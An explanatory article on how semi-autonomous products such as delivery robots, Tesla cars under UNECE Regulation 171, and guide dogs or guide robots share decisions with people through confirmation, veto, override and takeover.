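# Human confirmation and takeover in semi-autonomous products

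## What does it mean for a product to ask before it acts?

A semi-autonomous product acts without constant human attention but depends on a person for some decisions, or as a fallback when it cannot go on. Examples include cars that steer themselves on motorways, pavement delivery robots, guide robots for blind people, driverless taxis, and software agents that send emails or move files for a user. These products work without human help most of the time, but at certain steps they ask a person for input, usually because a mistake there would be serious.

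A delivery robot might stop at a kerb and wait for permission to cross, even though its software rates the crossing as safe, because its designer has ruled that it may not leave the kerb without permission. It sends a picture to an operator and waits for the word "go". The "go" is a confirmation, a person's explicit go-ahead without which the product does not take the proposed action. If the operator has been watching the camera feed all along, ready to correct or stop the robot, that is supervision. The designer could instead have let the robot announce that it will cross in five seconds and then cross unless the operator presses a button. Pressing the button would be a veto. If the operator uses a joystick to drive the robot across, control passes from the machine to a person, which is a takeover whether the operator wanted the controls or the robot asked for help.

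People say "the machine asked me" both when a product asks them to confirm an action and when it asks them to take over. Confirming takes one word and leaves the work to the machine, but taking over requires a person who can do the work and has time to start.

### The levels of automation

Engineers have sorted these arrangements on a scale since the 1970s. The scale began with *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed how people control undersea vehicles from a distance, especially their manipulators and sensors. A fully autonomous vehicle was beyond the technology of the day, so Sheridan and Verplank described the steps between doing everything by hand and leaving everything to the computer. Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, adds that they were also responding to people who talked as if a system either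 was automated or was not.

The original table ran to three pages. Most readers know it from a ten-line version, which appears in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. In plain words:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Lays out all the options |
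| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) points out that the 1978 title confined the scale to "a single elemental decisive step", an important limit that the short version dropped. The scale graded one decision at a time, and researchers only later applied it to whole machines. As originally written, it gives the delivery robot no single level. The robot may work at level 10 when it swerves round a pushchair and at level 5 when it reaches a kerb, and this mixture makes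 it semi-autonomous. Parasuraman and colleagues further divided the process into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting, so a machine can gather nearly all the information while making almost none of the decisions.

Johnson and colleagues also doubt that the levels run from less machine power to more. If a computer only lays out options but filters them first, and the person has no other way to learn what they were, it is unclear whether the person or the computer holds the power. The same objection applies to confirmation, because the robot has already picked the crossing, the moment and the picture by the time the operator reads its question.

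### Consent and exception

Levels 5 and 6 are the relevant ones for a product that asks before it acts. At level 5, called management by consent, the machine acts only after a person approves. At level 6, called management by exception, the machine acts unless a person objects within a set time. Other scales make the same distinction. A survey of definitions of automation by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, describes a five-level scale that Endsley and Kiris published in 1995. That scale separates "consensual" artificial intelligence, where the human concurs, from "monitored" artificial intelligence, where the human can only veto.

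Consent and exception look almost the same when the operator is attentive and agrees with the robot's proposal to cross the road, because the robot crosses either way. They differ when the operator is slow, distracted or out of the room. A robot that needs consent waits at the kerb until the operator approves, while one that works by exception crosses unless the operator objects in time.

Management by exception is the older idea, and it began in offices and factories. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, trace it to late nineteenth-century writers on business and to Frederick Taylor, who in 1911 wanted managers to receive only condensed reports in which an assistant had picked out the unusually good and bad results. In the 1970s, engineers gave the assistant's job to a computer. The phrase still has the broad meaning that a supervisor leaves a process alone until something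 looks wrong. Its narrowest form is a timed veto over a single action.

When a product acts unless someone objects, it is hard to know when to object. Dekker and Woods took working air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers through simulated incidents under a proposed system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only for exceptions. Stepping in early was hard to justify and added to the controllers' heavy workload, while stepping in late meant taking over a situation that was already going wrong. A computer that flagged the exceptions did not solve the problem, because its threshold was typically too early or too late. The study used an imagined future airspace, so it cannot show how often products on the market fail. But the problem is not specific to aircraft. An operator with five seconds to stop a robot has to object before the danger is clear,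 or wait until it is and perhaps run out of time.

The time a person has to veto an action therefore matters a good deal, and the scale's wording about it changed. The 1978 table had the computer inform the human "in plenty of time to stop it", while the ten-line version allows "a restricted time to veto". Johnson and colleagues also note that the original row listed no human "stop" function, although its description presupposes one, and that the arrangement works only if the person is following the computer's activity. A veto thus carries an unwritten duty to supervise, whereas a confirmation demands less of the person because the product can get their attention when it needs an answer.

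*Automation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 design standard, advises that where uncertainty and risk are greater, automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred action, which is level 4. The person who accepts the suggestion must also carry it out, and so probably has to think about it. Many consumer products cannot follow this advice because the user cannot carry out the action. A customer waiting for a parcel, for example, has no means of driving the delivery robot across the road, so the practical options are to have the customer approve the crossing, let them veto it, or let the robot decide.

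### The levels for cars

Cars have a scale of their own, from the engineering standards body SAE International. Three of its levels bear on asking:

- At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver must watch the road throughout.
- At Level 3, conditional automation, the car drives itself in set conditions and the driver may look away but must take over when the car asks.
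- At Level 4 the car does all the driving within a set area or set conditions and must bring itself to a safe stop if something fails, without relying on a driver to take over.

SAE's level numbers do not correspond to the ten levels above, and the two scales measure different things. SAE sorts cars by who does the driving and who takes over when the system fails. None of the three definitions depends on whether the car asks permission for a manoeuvre, so a Level 2 car may ask its driver to approve a lane change and a Level 4 taxi may send a question to an office. The SAE scale does include a formal request for takeover. SAE International's *Automated Driving*, an older summary of the standard, defines a "request to intervene" as a notification that the driver should promptly begin or resume driving. The law firm Simmons & Simmons reproduces SAE's table of roles in Simmons Wavelength's *Level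 of Driving Automation*, where the person at Level 3 is a "fallback-ready user", who must be receptive to such a request and act on it in good time.

### What silence means

A designer who makes a product ask a question also has to decide what the product does when nobody answers. Under management by consent, the product waits for a yes, whereas under management by exception it proceeds unless someone says no. A Level 2 car keeps driving while its driver does nothing, because the driver's silence is normal and doesn't signal a yes or a no.

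A Level 3 request for takeover is harder to handle because the car is moving, so it cannot simply wait for an answer, and it cannot keep driving itself for long. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) reports that SAE's 2021 revision added the term "failure mitigation strategy" for what the car does if the driver does not respond. The car may stop where it is with its hazard lights on or, more safely, pull over using a simpler backup system. A driver's failure to respond should matter least at Level 4. Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation* reproduces SAE's earlier wording, which has the car handle every aspect of driving even if a human fails to respond appropriately to a request.

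A product that asks before it acts must wait for an answer, and whether waiting is safe depends on the situation. A robot crossing a road can nearly always wait safely at the kerb, but stopping halfway across is about the worst thing it could do. In the fast lane of a motorway, stopping may be more dangerous than the manoeuvre that needs approval. Asking for approval therefore suits actions that the product can delay with little harm. For a software agent about to delete a folder, a pause does almost no harm. Asking does not suit a braking system, because waiting for approval would use up the time in which braking could help.

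### Whose judgement prevails

A product that asks before it acts also needs a rule for how much the person's answer counts. Under double approval, the product acts only if both the machine and the person judge the action safe. Under override, the person's answer replaces the machine's judgement. For a robot waiting to cross a road, the two rules give the same result in three of the four possible cases. The robot crosses if both judge it safe, and stays if the person refuses, whatever its software calculates. The rules differ only when the machine judges the crossing unsafe and the person tells it to go. The robot then stays at the kerb under double approval but crosses under override.

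Double approval and override also differ when the person doesn't answer. Under double approval, a missing answer counts as a missing approval, so the product doesn't act. Under override, there is no human decision to replace the machine's judgement until the person answers. The designer must therefore add a rule for what the product does in the meantime.

The case for override is that machines get stuck on things any person can see are harmless, such as a plastic bag or a puddle, and somebody must be able to release them. Under the FAA's standard, automation should not be able to veto a user's actions and leave the user without a means of override, unless there is too little time for the user to decide. This makes sense in a cockpit or a control room, where a trained person is responsible and the automation may offer only options that don't suit the situation. It makes less sense when the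 person giving the command cannot see the traffic. A guide dog vetoes a command when it refuses to lead its owner in front of a car, and few owners would want to remove that veto.

On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped opposite a school bus that was loading children. The bus's red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then contacted remote assistance, meaning a person elsewhere who gives a driverless vehicle information or advice but does not steer it. An agent in Michigan was asked whether this was a school bus with active signals and replied "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, though there was no crash.

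The car had stopped and then moved off after the agent answered its question, which looks like an override from outside. But the NTSB is still investigating, and its account does not establish how the software weighed the answer against what the cameras showed. A car that asks because it is unsure may have no firm judgement for a person to override. Double approval would have kept the car stationary only if its designers had counted "unsure" as a refusal, which anyone adopting double approval has to decide in advance. The agent was also answering a question of fact, and saying "No" had the effect of telling the car to go.

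### Two ways to be wrong

The Austin reply approved an unsafe action. An operator can also make the opposite mistake and refuse a safe one, for example by holding the robot at an empty street because a parked van looks as if it might move. A wrong refusal usually causes delay and frustration, while a wrong approval can kill someone. Much of the time, though, a wrong approval does no harm because the oncoming driver brakes, which is one reason people can keep making the mistake without learning of it.

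The catch rate is the share of unsafe proposals that the person refuses. Overall accuracy can be high even when the catch rate is zero. Suppose a robot proposes 1,000 crossings, 10 of them unsafe. A careful operator refuses 7 of the unsafe crossings and 20 of the 990 safe ones, which gives a catch rate of 70 per cent and 977 correct answers. A second operator presses "go" every time without looking up and gives 990 correct answers, but has a catch rate of zero, having approved all 10 unsafe crossings.

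The catch rate is also misleading on its own, because an operator who refuses every proposal scores 100 per cent but no parcels are delivered. Reports should therefore also include the share of safe proposals refused. A company that reports only how often its human reviewers agree with its machine has given neither figure.

Every confirmation relies on the person knowing or seeing something the machine does not, and looking before they answer. Either condition can fail on its own. An operator who studies the same blurred picture as the software may have little to add, unless experience tells them what the blur is. A passenger with a clear view of the street adds nothing by tapping "yes" while looking at a phone. The passenger has then approved the machine's judgement without checking it, and the product is no safer than if it had not asked. How often people do look is a matter for experiment,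 but there was early reason for doubt. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation was creating more and more jobs in which operators had very high levels of responsibility and very little to do.

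## How does a car ask its driver to confirm a manoeuvre?

In 2020 Tesla released a feature that stopped its cars at every traffic light they detected, even green ones, unless the driver explicitly gave permission to continue. It ran on top of the older Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and keeps its distance from the car ahead, and Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Those two functions together make a Level 2 system, so the driver was already responsible for watching the road.

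### A tap at the green light

Electrek, a news site about electric cars, published Tesla's instructions while a small group of owners was still testing the feature. According to Electrek's *Tesla self-driving traffic light and stop-sign interaction explained in leaked manual*, the exchange between car and driver went like this:

1. The cameras, helped by GPS data, detect a traffic light, stop sign or road marking ahead, and a message appears on the touchscreen.
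2. The car slows down, whatever the colour of the light, and the screen shows a red line where the car will stop.
3. The driver presses down the gear lever or briefly presses the accelerator.
4. The red line turns grey, and the car drives through and returns to its cruising speed.

If the driver does nothing at step 3, the car stops at the red line. This is management by consent, which the driver gives with just a tap of the foot.

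The car does not always proceed after the driver taps to confirm. According to *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a chapter of Tesla's current Model S manual, the car may still stop if the light turns yellow or red after the driver has confirmed but before the car reaches the junction. The driver then has to press the pedal again to move off. A tap at a stop sign also has no effect if the car has not yet come to a halt. The arrangement therefore resembles double approval, since the car needs the driver's confirmation but can still stop after receiving it.

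The confirmation procedure in Tesla's manual depends on the signal and on whether there is a vehicle in front. The driver must judge whether a cyclist is about to cross, and Tesla tells owners never to depend on the feature to determine when it is safe to continue. Even in a turning lane, the driver's confirming tap sends the car straight on. A driver who wants to turn must steer, which switches Autosteer off.

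If the driver doesn't respond, stopping is the cautious choice at a red light but can be dangerous at a green one, because the driver of the car behind has no reason to expect it. Tesla warns in its manual, and in an older Model Y edition of *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, that stopping at a green light may confuse other drivers and lead to a collision, injury or death. The driver also has only until the car reaches the stop line to respond.

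If the car is doing 50 km/h and the red line appears when the junction is 100 metres away, gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared takes about 48 metres. That leaves the driver 52 metres, or a little under four seconds, to answer before the car has to start braking. A driver who wants a smooth ride will answer early, and Tesla says that a tap at any time after the red line appears keeps the slowing to a minimum. But an early tap is a poor check, because the further away the junction is, the less the driver can see of what may be coming across it.

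If no red line appears, the car does not ask for confirmation, and it does not slow down or stop. A tree or a lorry may hide the signal from the cameras, the junction may lie just over a hill, and even the latest maps leave out some lights. The display may also show a light as "faded", which means the car does not treat it as applying to its own lane. Confirmation cannot protect the driver at a junction the car has failed to detect, and a driver who has learned that the car stops unless told otherwise will wrongly expect it to stop there.

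### How Tesla relaxed the request

Tesla began to remove the request within months. It told owners in the test programme that the car would no longer need confirmation at a green light if there was a vehicle ahead of it and it was not in a turning lane, according to the notice quoted in Electrek's *Tesla starts to enable cars to automatically drive through green lights*. Electrek said the change was smaller than it looked, because a Tesla waiting at a red light with only cruise control on would already follow the car ahead when the light changed.

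The exception survives in the current manual with a further condition. The car goes through a green light without asking if

- the vehicle in front is continuing through the junction,
- the Tesla is not in a turning lane, and
- the car can detect the driver's hands on the steering wheel or yoke.

The red line on the display then turns green. Six years after the first release, a driver who reaches a green light with no car in front must still tap to confirm, and Tesla still labels the feature a beta. The Model S instructions no longer list the gear lever as a way to confirm, only the accelerator.

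The exception has some logic, because a car driving through the junction ahead is decent evidence, from a human driver with a better view, that the light is green and the way is clear. But the Tesla arrives a second or two later, when the light may have changed or a pedestrian may have stepped out. The hands-on condition checks only that a person is holding the wheel, not whether that person has looked at the junction.

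Tesla had earlier done the same with lane changes. According to Electrek, its automatic lane change at first needed the driver's confirmation, and Tesla made it fully automatic after gathering data from its cars and improving the feature. Electrek gives no figures for those data, so it is unclear whether Tesla looked at what share of the car's mistakes drivers caught or only at how often they agreed.

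Tesla's more ambitious system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), handles junctions and turns without a tap for each one, but requires the driver to supervise. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels-based road-safety organisation, described what was at stake in its approval as hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads. Tesla has since renamed the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" (ETSC, *Q&A*, 2026). The intersection feature and the supervised system are both Level 2, and the law treats the driver the same way in both. But if the driver stops paying attention, the intersection feature stops the car at the next green light, while the supervised system keeps driving until its monitoring detects the inattention.

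### Three ways to begin a manoeuvre

Much of the world outside the United States regulates these requests through the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), where governments agree on common technical rules for vehicles. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) has been in force since 22 September 2024 and covers Level 2 systems, which it calls driver control assistance systems.

A manoeuvre, in the regulation, is a change of trajectory that takes the vehicle at least partly out of "its original lane or direction of travel". Lane changes and turns qualify. Driving straight over a junction at a green light, read literally, does not, so Tesla's best-known confirmation falls outside the rules on confirming manoeuvres. For everything inside them, the regulation distinguishes three ways to begin:

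| How the manoeuvre begins | What must happen first | If the driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Driver-initiated | The driver "has commanded the system to perform the manoeuvre" | The car does not start it |
| Driver-confirmed | The driver "has acknowledged the system's intention" | The car does not start it |
| System-initiated | The driver "is given sufficient notice to react" | The car goes ahead |

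A driver-confirmed manoeuvre is management by consent, and a system-initiated one is management by exception. In a driver-initiated manoeuvre, the car does not ask for confirmation. For example, the driver flicks the indicator and the car changes lane when it is safe. In all three cases, the car monitors the driver's hands and eyes, and may begin the manoeuvre only if it has not detected that the driver is disengaged.

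The rules for driver-confirmed manoeuvres are the most detailed, and they require both the driver's confirmation and checks by the car. The car must show a specific visual signal and give the driver enough time to respond. It may propose a manoeuvre only for a justifiable reason, and must not propose one that would cross lane markings illegally. Even after the driver confirms, the car must not start the manoeuvre if something obstructs the target lane or the reason for the manoeuvre no longer applies. For example, a car that proposed overtaking a lorry should cancel the manoeuvre if the lorry turns off while the driver is still checking the mirror.

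For lane changes the regulation puts numbers on the machine's own check. A car coming up from behind must not have to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared, and the gap must never shrink below the distance the lane-changing car travels in one second. The driver behind also gets an allowance for reacting. It is 0.4 seconds if the sensors have had the approaching car in full view for at least a second while the lane-changing car was moving towards the line, and 1.4 seconds otherwise. If *v* is the speed of the lane-changing car, *d* the extra speed of the car behind and *t* the allowance, the gap needed at the start is

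*d* × *t* + *d*² / (2 × 3) + *v* × 1 second.

At 100 km/h, with another car approaching at 130, this comes to about 43 metres with the short allowance and 51 with the long one. If the sensors detect no vehicle behind, the car must act as if one were just out of range, travelling at the speed limit or 130 km/h, whichever is lower. For a change that the car itself proposes, the assumed speed is 10 per cent above the limit, again capped at 130. The car must also aim not to make an approaching vehicle brake unless the traffic makes it necessary. UNECE thus requires more caution when the car proposes the change, which makes sense if a driver who commands one has probably looked first.

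None of this shifts responsibility away from the driver. According to the regulation's introduction, a system must be designed to follow national traffic rules in manoeuvres it begins, but it only assists with manoeuvres the driver begins and does not ensure that they comply. "In either case, the responsibility remains with the driver." The introduction also says that cars may not fully comply in driver-confirmed or system-initiated manoeuvres, because the rules vary so much between countries, and that the driver's continued involvement is considered to make up for this. The driver may therefore have to catch a breach of local traffic rules in a manoeuvre that was not the driver's idea.

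To keep the driver involved, the original text requires the car to monitor hands and eyes. It must issue a warning within five seconds of the hands leaving the wheel, or within ten if the eyes are on the road, and within five seconds of the eyes leaving the road. The warnings then escalate, and if the driver never responds, the car brings itself to a safe stop. Looking at the dashboard counts as looking away, so a driver who reads a request on the instrument panel has to look up again before the car may act on the answer. That order is sensible, but the minimum look that counts as renewed attention is 200 milliseconds, which is too short to search a mirror for a motorcycle. Manufacturers must require a longer look where the situation demands it and must deal with repeated short glances away. The larger limitation, which UNECE acknowledges, is that the monitoring detects physical signs and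 cannot directly assess whether the driver's mind is on the road.

### What the amendments of 2025 and 2026 allow

In the original regulation, the section on system-initiated manoeuvres contained only a heading and the word "Reserved". Other parts of the text still referred to these manoeuvres, such as a rule that the car should give notice at least three seconds ahead where possible. Governments later removed these references from the original version to prevent misreadings. According to the database GlobalAutoRegs, 41 of the 61 parties applying the regulation were present for the vote, and all 41 voted in favour.

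The permission came through separate amendments, which add new versions of the regulation. The first, called the "01 series", was proposed in December 2024. UNECE's *UN R171* (2024) summarises it as allowing systems that start manoeuvres themselves, that skip requests to put hands on the wheel, or both. No party objected within the six months allowed, and the amendment became binding on 26 September 2025, according to the United Nations depositary notice (2025). It limited system-initiated manoeuvres to motorways, according to *Tesla FSD için Avrupa'da kritik aşamaya geçiliyor* from the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, though the article gives the regulation the wrong number.

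The 2026 amendment, the "02 series", extends system-initiated manoeuvres to roads other than motorways and to periods when the car is not asking for hands on the wheel, according to UNECE's summary of the proposal, *UN R171* (2026). Under the new rules, according to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), a car may, for example, overtake without the driver's explicit confirmation, with hands off on motorways and hands on everywhere else, including city streets.

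| Version of Regulation 171 | What the car may start by itself | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | Nothing | In force since 22 September 2024 |
| 2025 amendment | Manoeuvres on motorways | Binding since 26 September 2025 |
| 2026 amendment | Manoeuvres on motorways with hands off, and on all roads with hands on | Adopted in June 2026, expected to take effect in January 2027 |

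UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026), a secretariat note, records the amendment's adoption in June. After adoption, UNECE notifies the countries that apply the regulation, and the change takes effect unless a blocking minority objects within six months (European Commission, 2025). Counting from the end of June, the amendment could take effect in January 2027 at the earliest, so at the start of December it was still in its waiting period and no UN rule in force yet covered system-initiated turns on city streets.

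Experts also disagree about what counts as a motorway. UNECE's *UN R171* (2026) outlines a supplement to the 2025 version that would let cars withhold hands-on requests on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h. A companion document, UNECE's *UN R171* (2026), defines such a road as having at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more and a physical barrier between directions, with no level crossings, pedestrian crossings or road junctions on the same level. In expert discussions in May 2026, China's representative called the idea incompatible with the Chinese classification of roads, and France's understood it to belong to the 2026 version only. The supplement went forward for a vote in November 2026.

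Tesla is seeking approval in Europe partly outside this timetable. DonanımHaber reported that the company had applied for national exemptions, notably in the Netherlands. In April 2026, ETSC objected that a committee of EU member states could allow hands-off city driving across the EU on the basis of a single national approval. The committee had not voted by 1 December, and ETSC expected it might vote on 15 December.

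### The case for and against letting the car begin

ETSC mainly objects that drivers pay less attention as the system becomes more capable, and that under the amendment the least attentive drivers have the hardest task. Frank Mütze, its automation specialist, pointed out that drivers must watch a complex machine for long stretches and then intervene in a split second, while remaining fully liable in law for everything the car does. ETSC also argued that eye-tracking can't detect whether a driver who faces the road is thinking about something else. It complained that Europe has no central agency to collect reports of crashes under assisted driving and investigate them, whereas manufacturers in the United States must report such crashes to a federal regulator.

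UNECE had already agreed with its critics on two of these points. The introduction to the original regulation states that the better a system is, the more likely the driver is to trust it and supervise it less, and it acknowledges that monitoring has limits. The dispute is therefore about whether warnings and cameras can limit this drop in supervision when the car no longer waits for the driver's confirmation.

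Norway's representative in the negotiations raised a narrower objection. According to the session reports attached to UNECE's *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), he welcomed the 2026 text's improvements to driver monitoring but feared that combining hands-off driving with system-initiated manoeuvres might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. In June 2026 the same governments adopted a separate regulation for automated driving systems, which UNECE defines as able to operate without a driver under set conditions. A Level 2 car that overtakes unprompted while the driver's hands are off the wheel may feel much the same to the driver, who is still legally responsible for any mistake.

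China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions before amending the regulation again, and Norway's representative asked a similar question. The chair of the drafting group answered that each amendment added new uses and was not meant to repair safety defects in earlier versions. The chair of the parent working party added that he expected the regulation to improve safety and would welcome data from all delegations. This is a weak reply to a request for evidence, because it explains why the amendments came so quickly but not whether removing the confirmation does any harm.

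Manufacturers argue mostly that assisted driving is convenient and helps in difficult traffic. In November 2026 Mercedes-Benz announced that it was the first carmaker to win German approval under Regulation 171 for assisted driving over a whole journey. *Mercedes-Benz becomes first carmaker to get regulatory approval* (2026) reports the company's claim that one press of a steering-wheel button starts the assistance, which then covers merging, turning at junctions and moving off at traffic lights, in dense city traffic as well as on motorways. The system remains at Level 2. Selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich were to get it from December, and the rest of Germany in the first half of 2027. Mercedes-Benz also cited extensive testing before the approval, but the report gives no safety results.

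The supporting governments' votes are better documented than their reasons. The Council of the EU (2025) committed the Union to vote for a list of proposals at the March 2025 session, citing their benefits. A Council of the EU paper for the June 2026 session lists Regulation 171 among nearly a hundred regulations to be modified at once. Votes on packages of that size show that no large bloc wanted to stop the amendments, but they give little evidence of how closely anyone considered this one.

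Distraction is a better argument for the amendments than convenience. A request for confirmation draws the driver's eyes to a display just before the car changes lane, which has no benefit if the driver says yes by reflex. If most confirmations are like that, removing them does little harm and may leave drivers more attention for the road. But if drivers do check their mirrors before they answer, the amendments remove a second check when it is most useful. Whether the amendments are justified therefore depends on how often drivers catch an unsafe manoeuvre when asked to confirm it, and neither ETSC nor the manufacturers have offered a figure.

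### Which lane change drivers prefer

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, surveyed more than 1,000 drivers across the United States while developing its safeguard ratings for partially automated driving systems. The survey covered lane centring, automated lane changing and driver monitoring. *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* (2022) reports that drivers "overwhelmingly" preferred physically triggering each lane change to having the software decide when to start without any action from them, though IIHS gave no percentage.

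More drivers also preferred hands-on versions of both lane centring and lane changing to hands-free ones. IIHS found that, for lane centring, around two-thirds of interested drivers who preferred the hands-on form or had no preference would buy a car with a hands-on version, while fewer than half would buy one with a hands-free version. Among those who preferred hands-free, more than three-quarters would buy either version. On these answers, a manufacturer loses few customers by requiring hands on the wheel. More than half of the drivers said they would be at least somewhat likely to buy automated lane changing in some form if price did not matter.

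The survey is good evidence against the claim that buyers want as much automation as they can get. It is weaker evidence about confirmation, because drivers were choosing between lane changes they trigger themselves and ones the software starts. A driver-confirmed change lies between the two, since the car chooses the moment and the driver approves it. Stated preferences can also shift with use, and these drivers answered in 2022, before cars that overtake unprompted were on general sale in Europe. Some of those who wanted hands-free lane centring said it would give them more opportunity to do other things while driving, which bears on ETSC's fears.

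## How does a blind traveller share the decision to cross with a guide dog or robot?

A driver can check the mirror before confirming a lane change, but a blind pedestrian has to judge traffic mostly by ear before crossing a road, and relies on a guide dog, or perhaps one day a robot, to notice what they don't hear. Guide dog handlers have a well-tested way of sharing this decision with their dogs, and several robot designers have tried to copy it.

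### The command and the refusal

Before building the robot guide dog described in *Transforming a Quadruped into a Guide Robot for the Visually Impaired* (2023), Kim, Kothari and colleagues interviewed guide dog users about how handler and dog divide the work. The handler knows the route and gives directions such as "go straight" or "turn left", while the dog follows the path and avoids collisions. The dog does not know where they are going unless the pair often make the same journey.

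Guide Dogs for the Blind's *Guide Dog Class Lecture*, from an American school that trains dogs and their handlers, sets out what happens at a kerb:

1. The dog slows for the kerb, and the handler finds the edge with one foot and points that foot in the direction of travel.
2. The handler listens to the traffic and decides when to cross.
3. The handler says "forward" and waits for the dog to step into the street.
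4. The dog leads at its usual pace, and the handler follows without hurrying it.

The dog can refuse at step 3. Mirsky and Stone (2021) call this intelligent disobedience in *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge*. The dog disobeys a command that would endanger its handler and may even insist on a different course. Handlers say "hop up" to urge on a stalled dog, but dogs learn to ignore this too if they perceive danger.

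A handler and guide dog use double approval, crossing only if the handler gives the command and the dog acts on it. The person proposes and the dog can refuse, which reverses the roles in a Tesla at a green light. The handler listens while the dog mostly looks, so each may notice a car that the other misses.

The dog's refusal is a good reason to wait, but its stepping off the kerb is much weaker evidence that the road is clear, because the dog may only have noticed nothing to stop it. The school therefore teaches handlers to read the traffic themselves. If the dog hesitates, the handler should reassess before repeating the command, especially now that hybrid and electric cars can be hard to hear at low speed. If a car is blocking the crosswalk, the handler should let the dog wait rather than direct it around the car, since the dog would already have gone round if there were room.

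A handler who realises that the command was a mistake can stop the dog, praise it so that it isn't confused, and step back to the kerb. But once the pair have taken more than a couple of strides, the school advises continuing, because a driver may be expecting them to clear the road and because turning round can disorient them.

### Reading a crossing by ear

Handlers learn to tell traffic running beside them from traffic passing in front of them. At a junction with a stop sign, Guide Dogs for the Blind recommends crossing when the handler can detect no traffic nearby. The next best time is when the handler can hear traffic but it is far enough away to cross safely. The third is when cars in the nearest lane alongside the handler accelerate through the junction after stopping. Those cars help to hold back the cross traffic.

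At traffic lights, the handler listens for the surge of engines as the traffic alongside starts to move. A handler who arrives mid-cycle should wait for the next surge, because they can't hear how much of the green remains. Some lights give turning cars a separate phase, so a surge doesn't always mean it is time to cross. Others respond to a sensor in the road, and a single car may trigger a green that gives a pedestrian only seven seconds. If the handler can find the pedestrian button, pressing it may lengthen the phase.

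The school also warns handlers not to cross just because they hear other pedestrians set off, since those people may be jaywalking. It advises against crossing if they hear sirens or if other noise masks the traffic.

A phone app can do part of this work. In a video, the disability-rights lawyer Haben Girma (2023) points her phone at a pedestrian signal, and an app called OKO beeps and vibrates slowly while the signal is red and faster when it changes. She puts the phone in her pocket and says "Forward!", and her dog Mylo leads her across. Girma decides when to cross, but the dog can still refuse. The app reports only the signal, so she and Mylo must still notice a driver who turns across their path or runs the red light.

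### When a quiet road is not a clear road

At many crossings, no signal or stop sign controls the traffic on the road being crossed. Waiting there until the road is quiet is not always enough. *Teaching students to recognize and deal with Situations of Uncertainty* (Troisi and Sauerburger, 2022) gives the example of a street that takes seven seconds to cross, where approaching cars can be heard only when they are less than seven seconds away.

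Suppose cars on that street become audible four seconds away. A pedestrian who listens properly and hears nothing could step off the kerb when a car is five seconds away, and the car would arrive with two seconds of the crossing left. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 97 metres in the seven seconds the crossing takes, so a pedestrian would need to hear cars from that far away to be confident that silence meant a clear road. A hill or a bend can make that impossible.

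Troisi and Sauerburger, both mobility instructors, call such a crossing a Situation of Uncertainty. A crossing where the pedestrian can hear every approaching car early enough is a Situation of Confidence. A pedestrian usually clears the near-side traffic in about half the time it takes to cross the whole street, so they may have enough warning of cars from one direction but not the other. The whole crossing is then a Situation of Uncertainty.

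They teach students to recognise the difference without counting or using a watch:

1. The student imagines crossing the street and says when they would have reached the other side, while the instructor checks with a stopwatch. Most people learn to judge this to within about a second in five to ten minutes.
2. The student waits for quiet and reports the first hint of a vehicle. The instructor times the vehicle until it passes, and the student guesses whether the warning was longer or shorter than the crossing time before hearing the answer.
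3. After enough vehicles, the student concludes whether silence is a reliable guide at that crossing at that moment.

In the second step, the instructor praises students who report a car that turns out not to exist. Without this praise, students might wait until they were certain and lose seconds of warning.

In the third step, a single warning shorter than the crossing time, or close to it, makes the crossing uncertain. The crossing is also uncertain if there are too few cars to judge from or if the warnings vary widely, such as from 12 to 25 seconds, presumably because the next car's warning may fall outside that range. In one example, a student needed up to 13 seconds to cross a residential street. She said the street was quiet while her instructor could still hear a car driving away. She then reported another car, which arrived three seconds later.

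A student who is uncertain about a crossing may still decide to use it. Troisi and Sauerburger teach students to consider who has the right of way, how likely an undetected car is to surprise them, how likely it would then be to hit them, and how badly it would hurt them. They cite US government figures of about a 20 per cent chance of serious injury or death below 32 km/h and 70 per cent above 73 km/h. The student can also ask for help, cross elsewhere or not make the trip.

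These judgements do not stay valid for long. A blind man and his guide dog died at a crossing outside Philadelphia in 2010. An analysis of the site a few weeks later found that silence was not a reliable sign that it was clear to cross on a Friday afternoon, but was reliable on a Saturday evening. The authorities had installed an accessible pedestrian signal a few blocks away at the man's request.

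### From MELDOG to Glide

Kim and colleagues describe MELDOG, a Japanese project of the late 1970s, as the earliest guide robot. According to Mirsky and Stone, its engineers, Tachi and Komoriya, were the first to build a robotic guide dog for avoiding collisions, and they already discussed how it could intelligently disobey a command when there was an obstacle.

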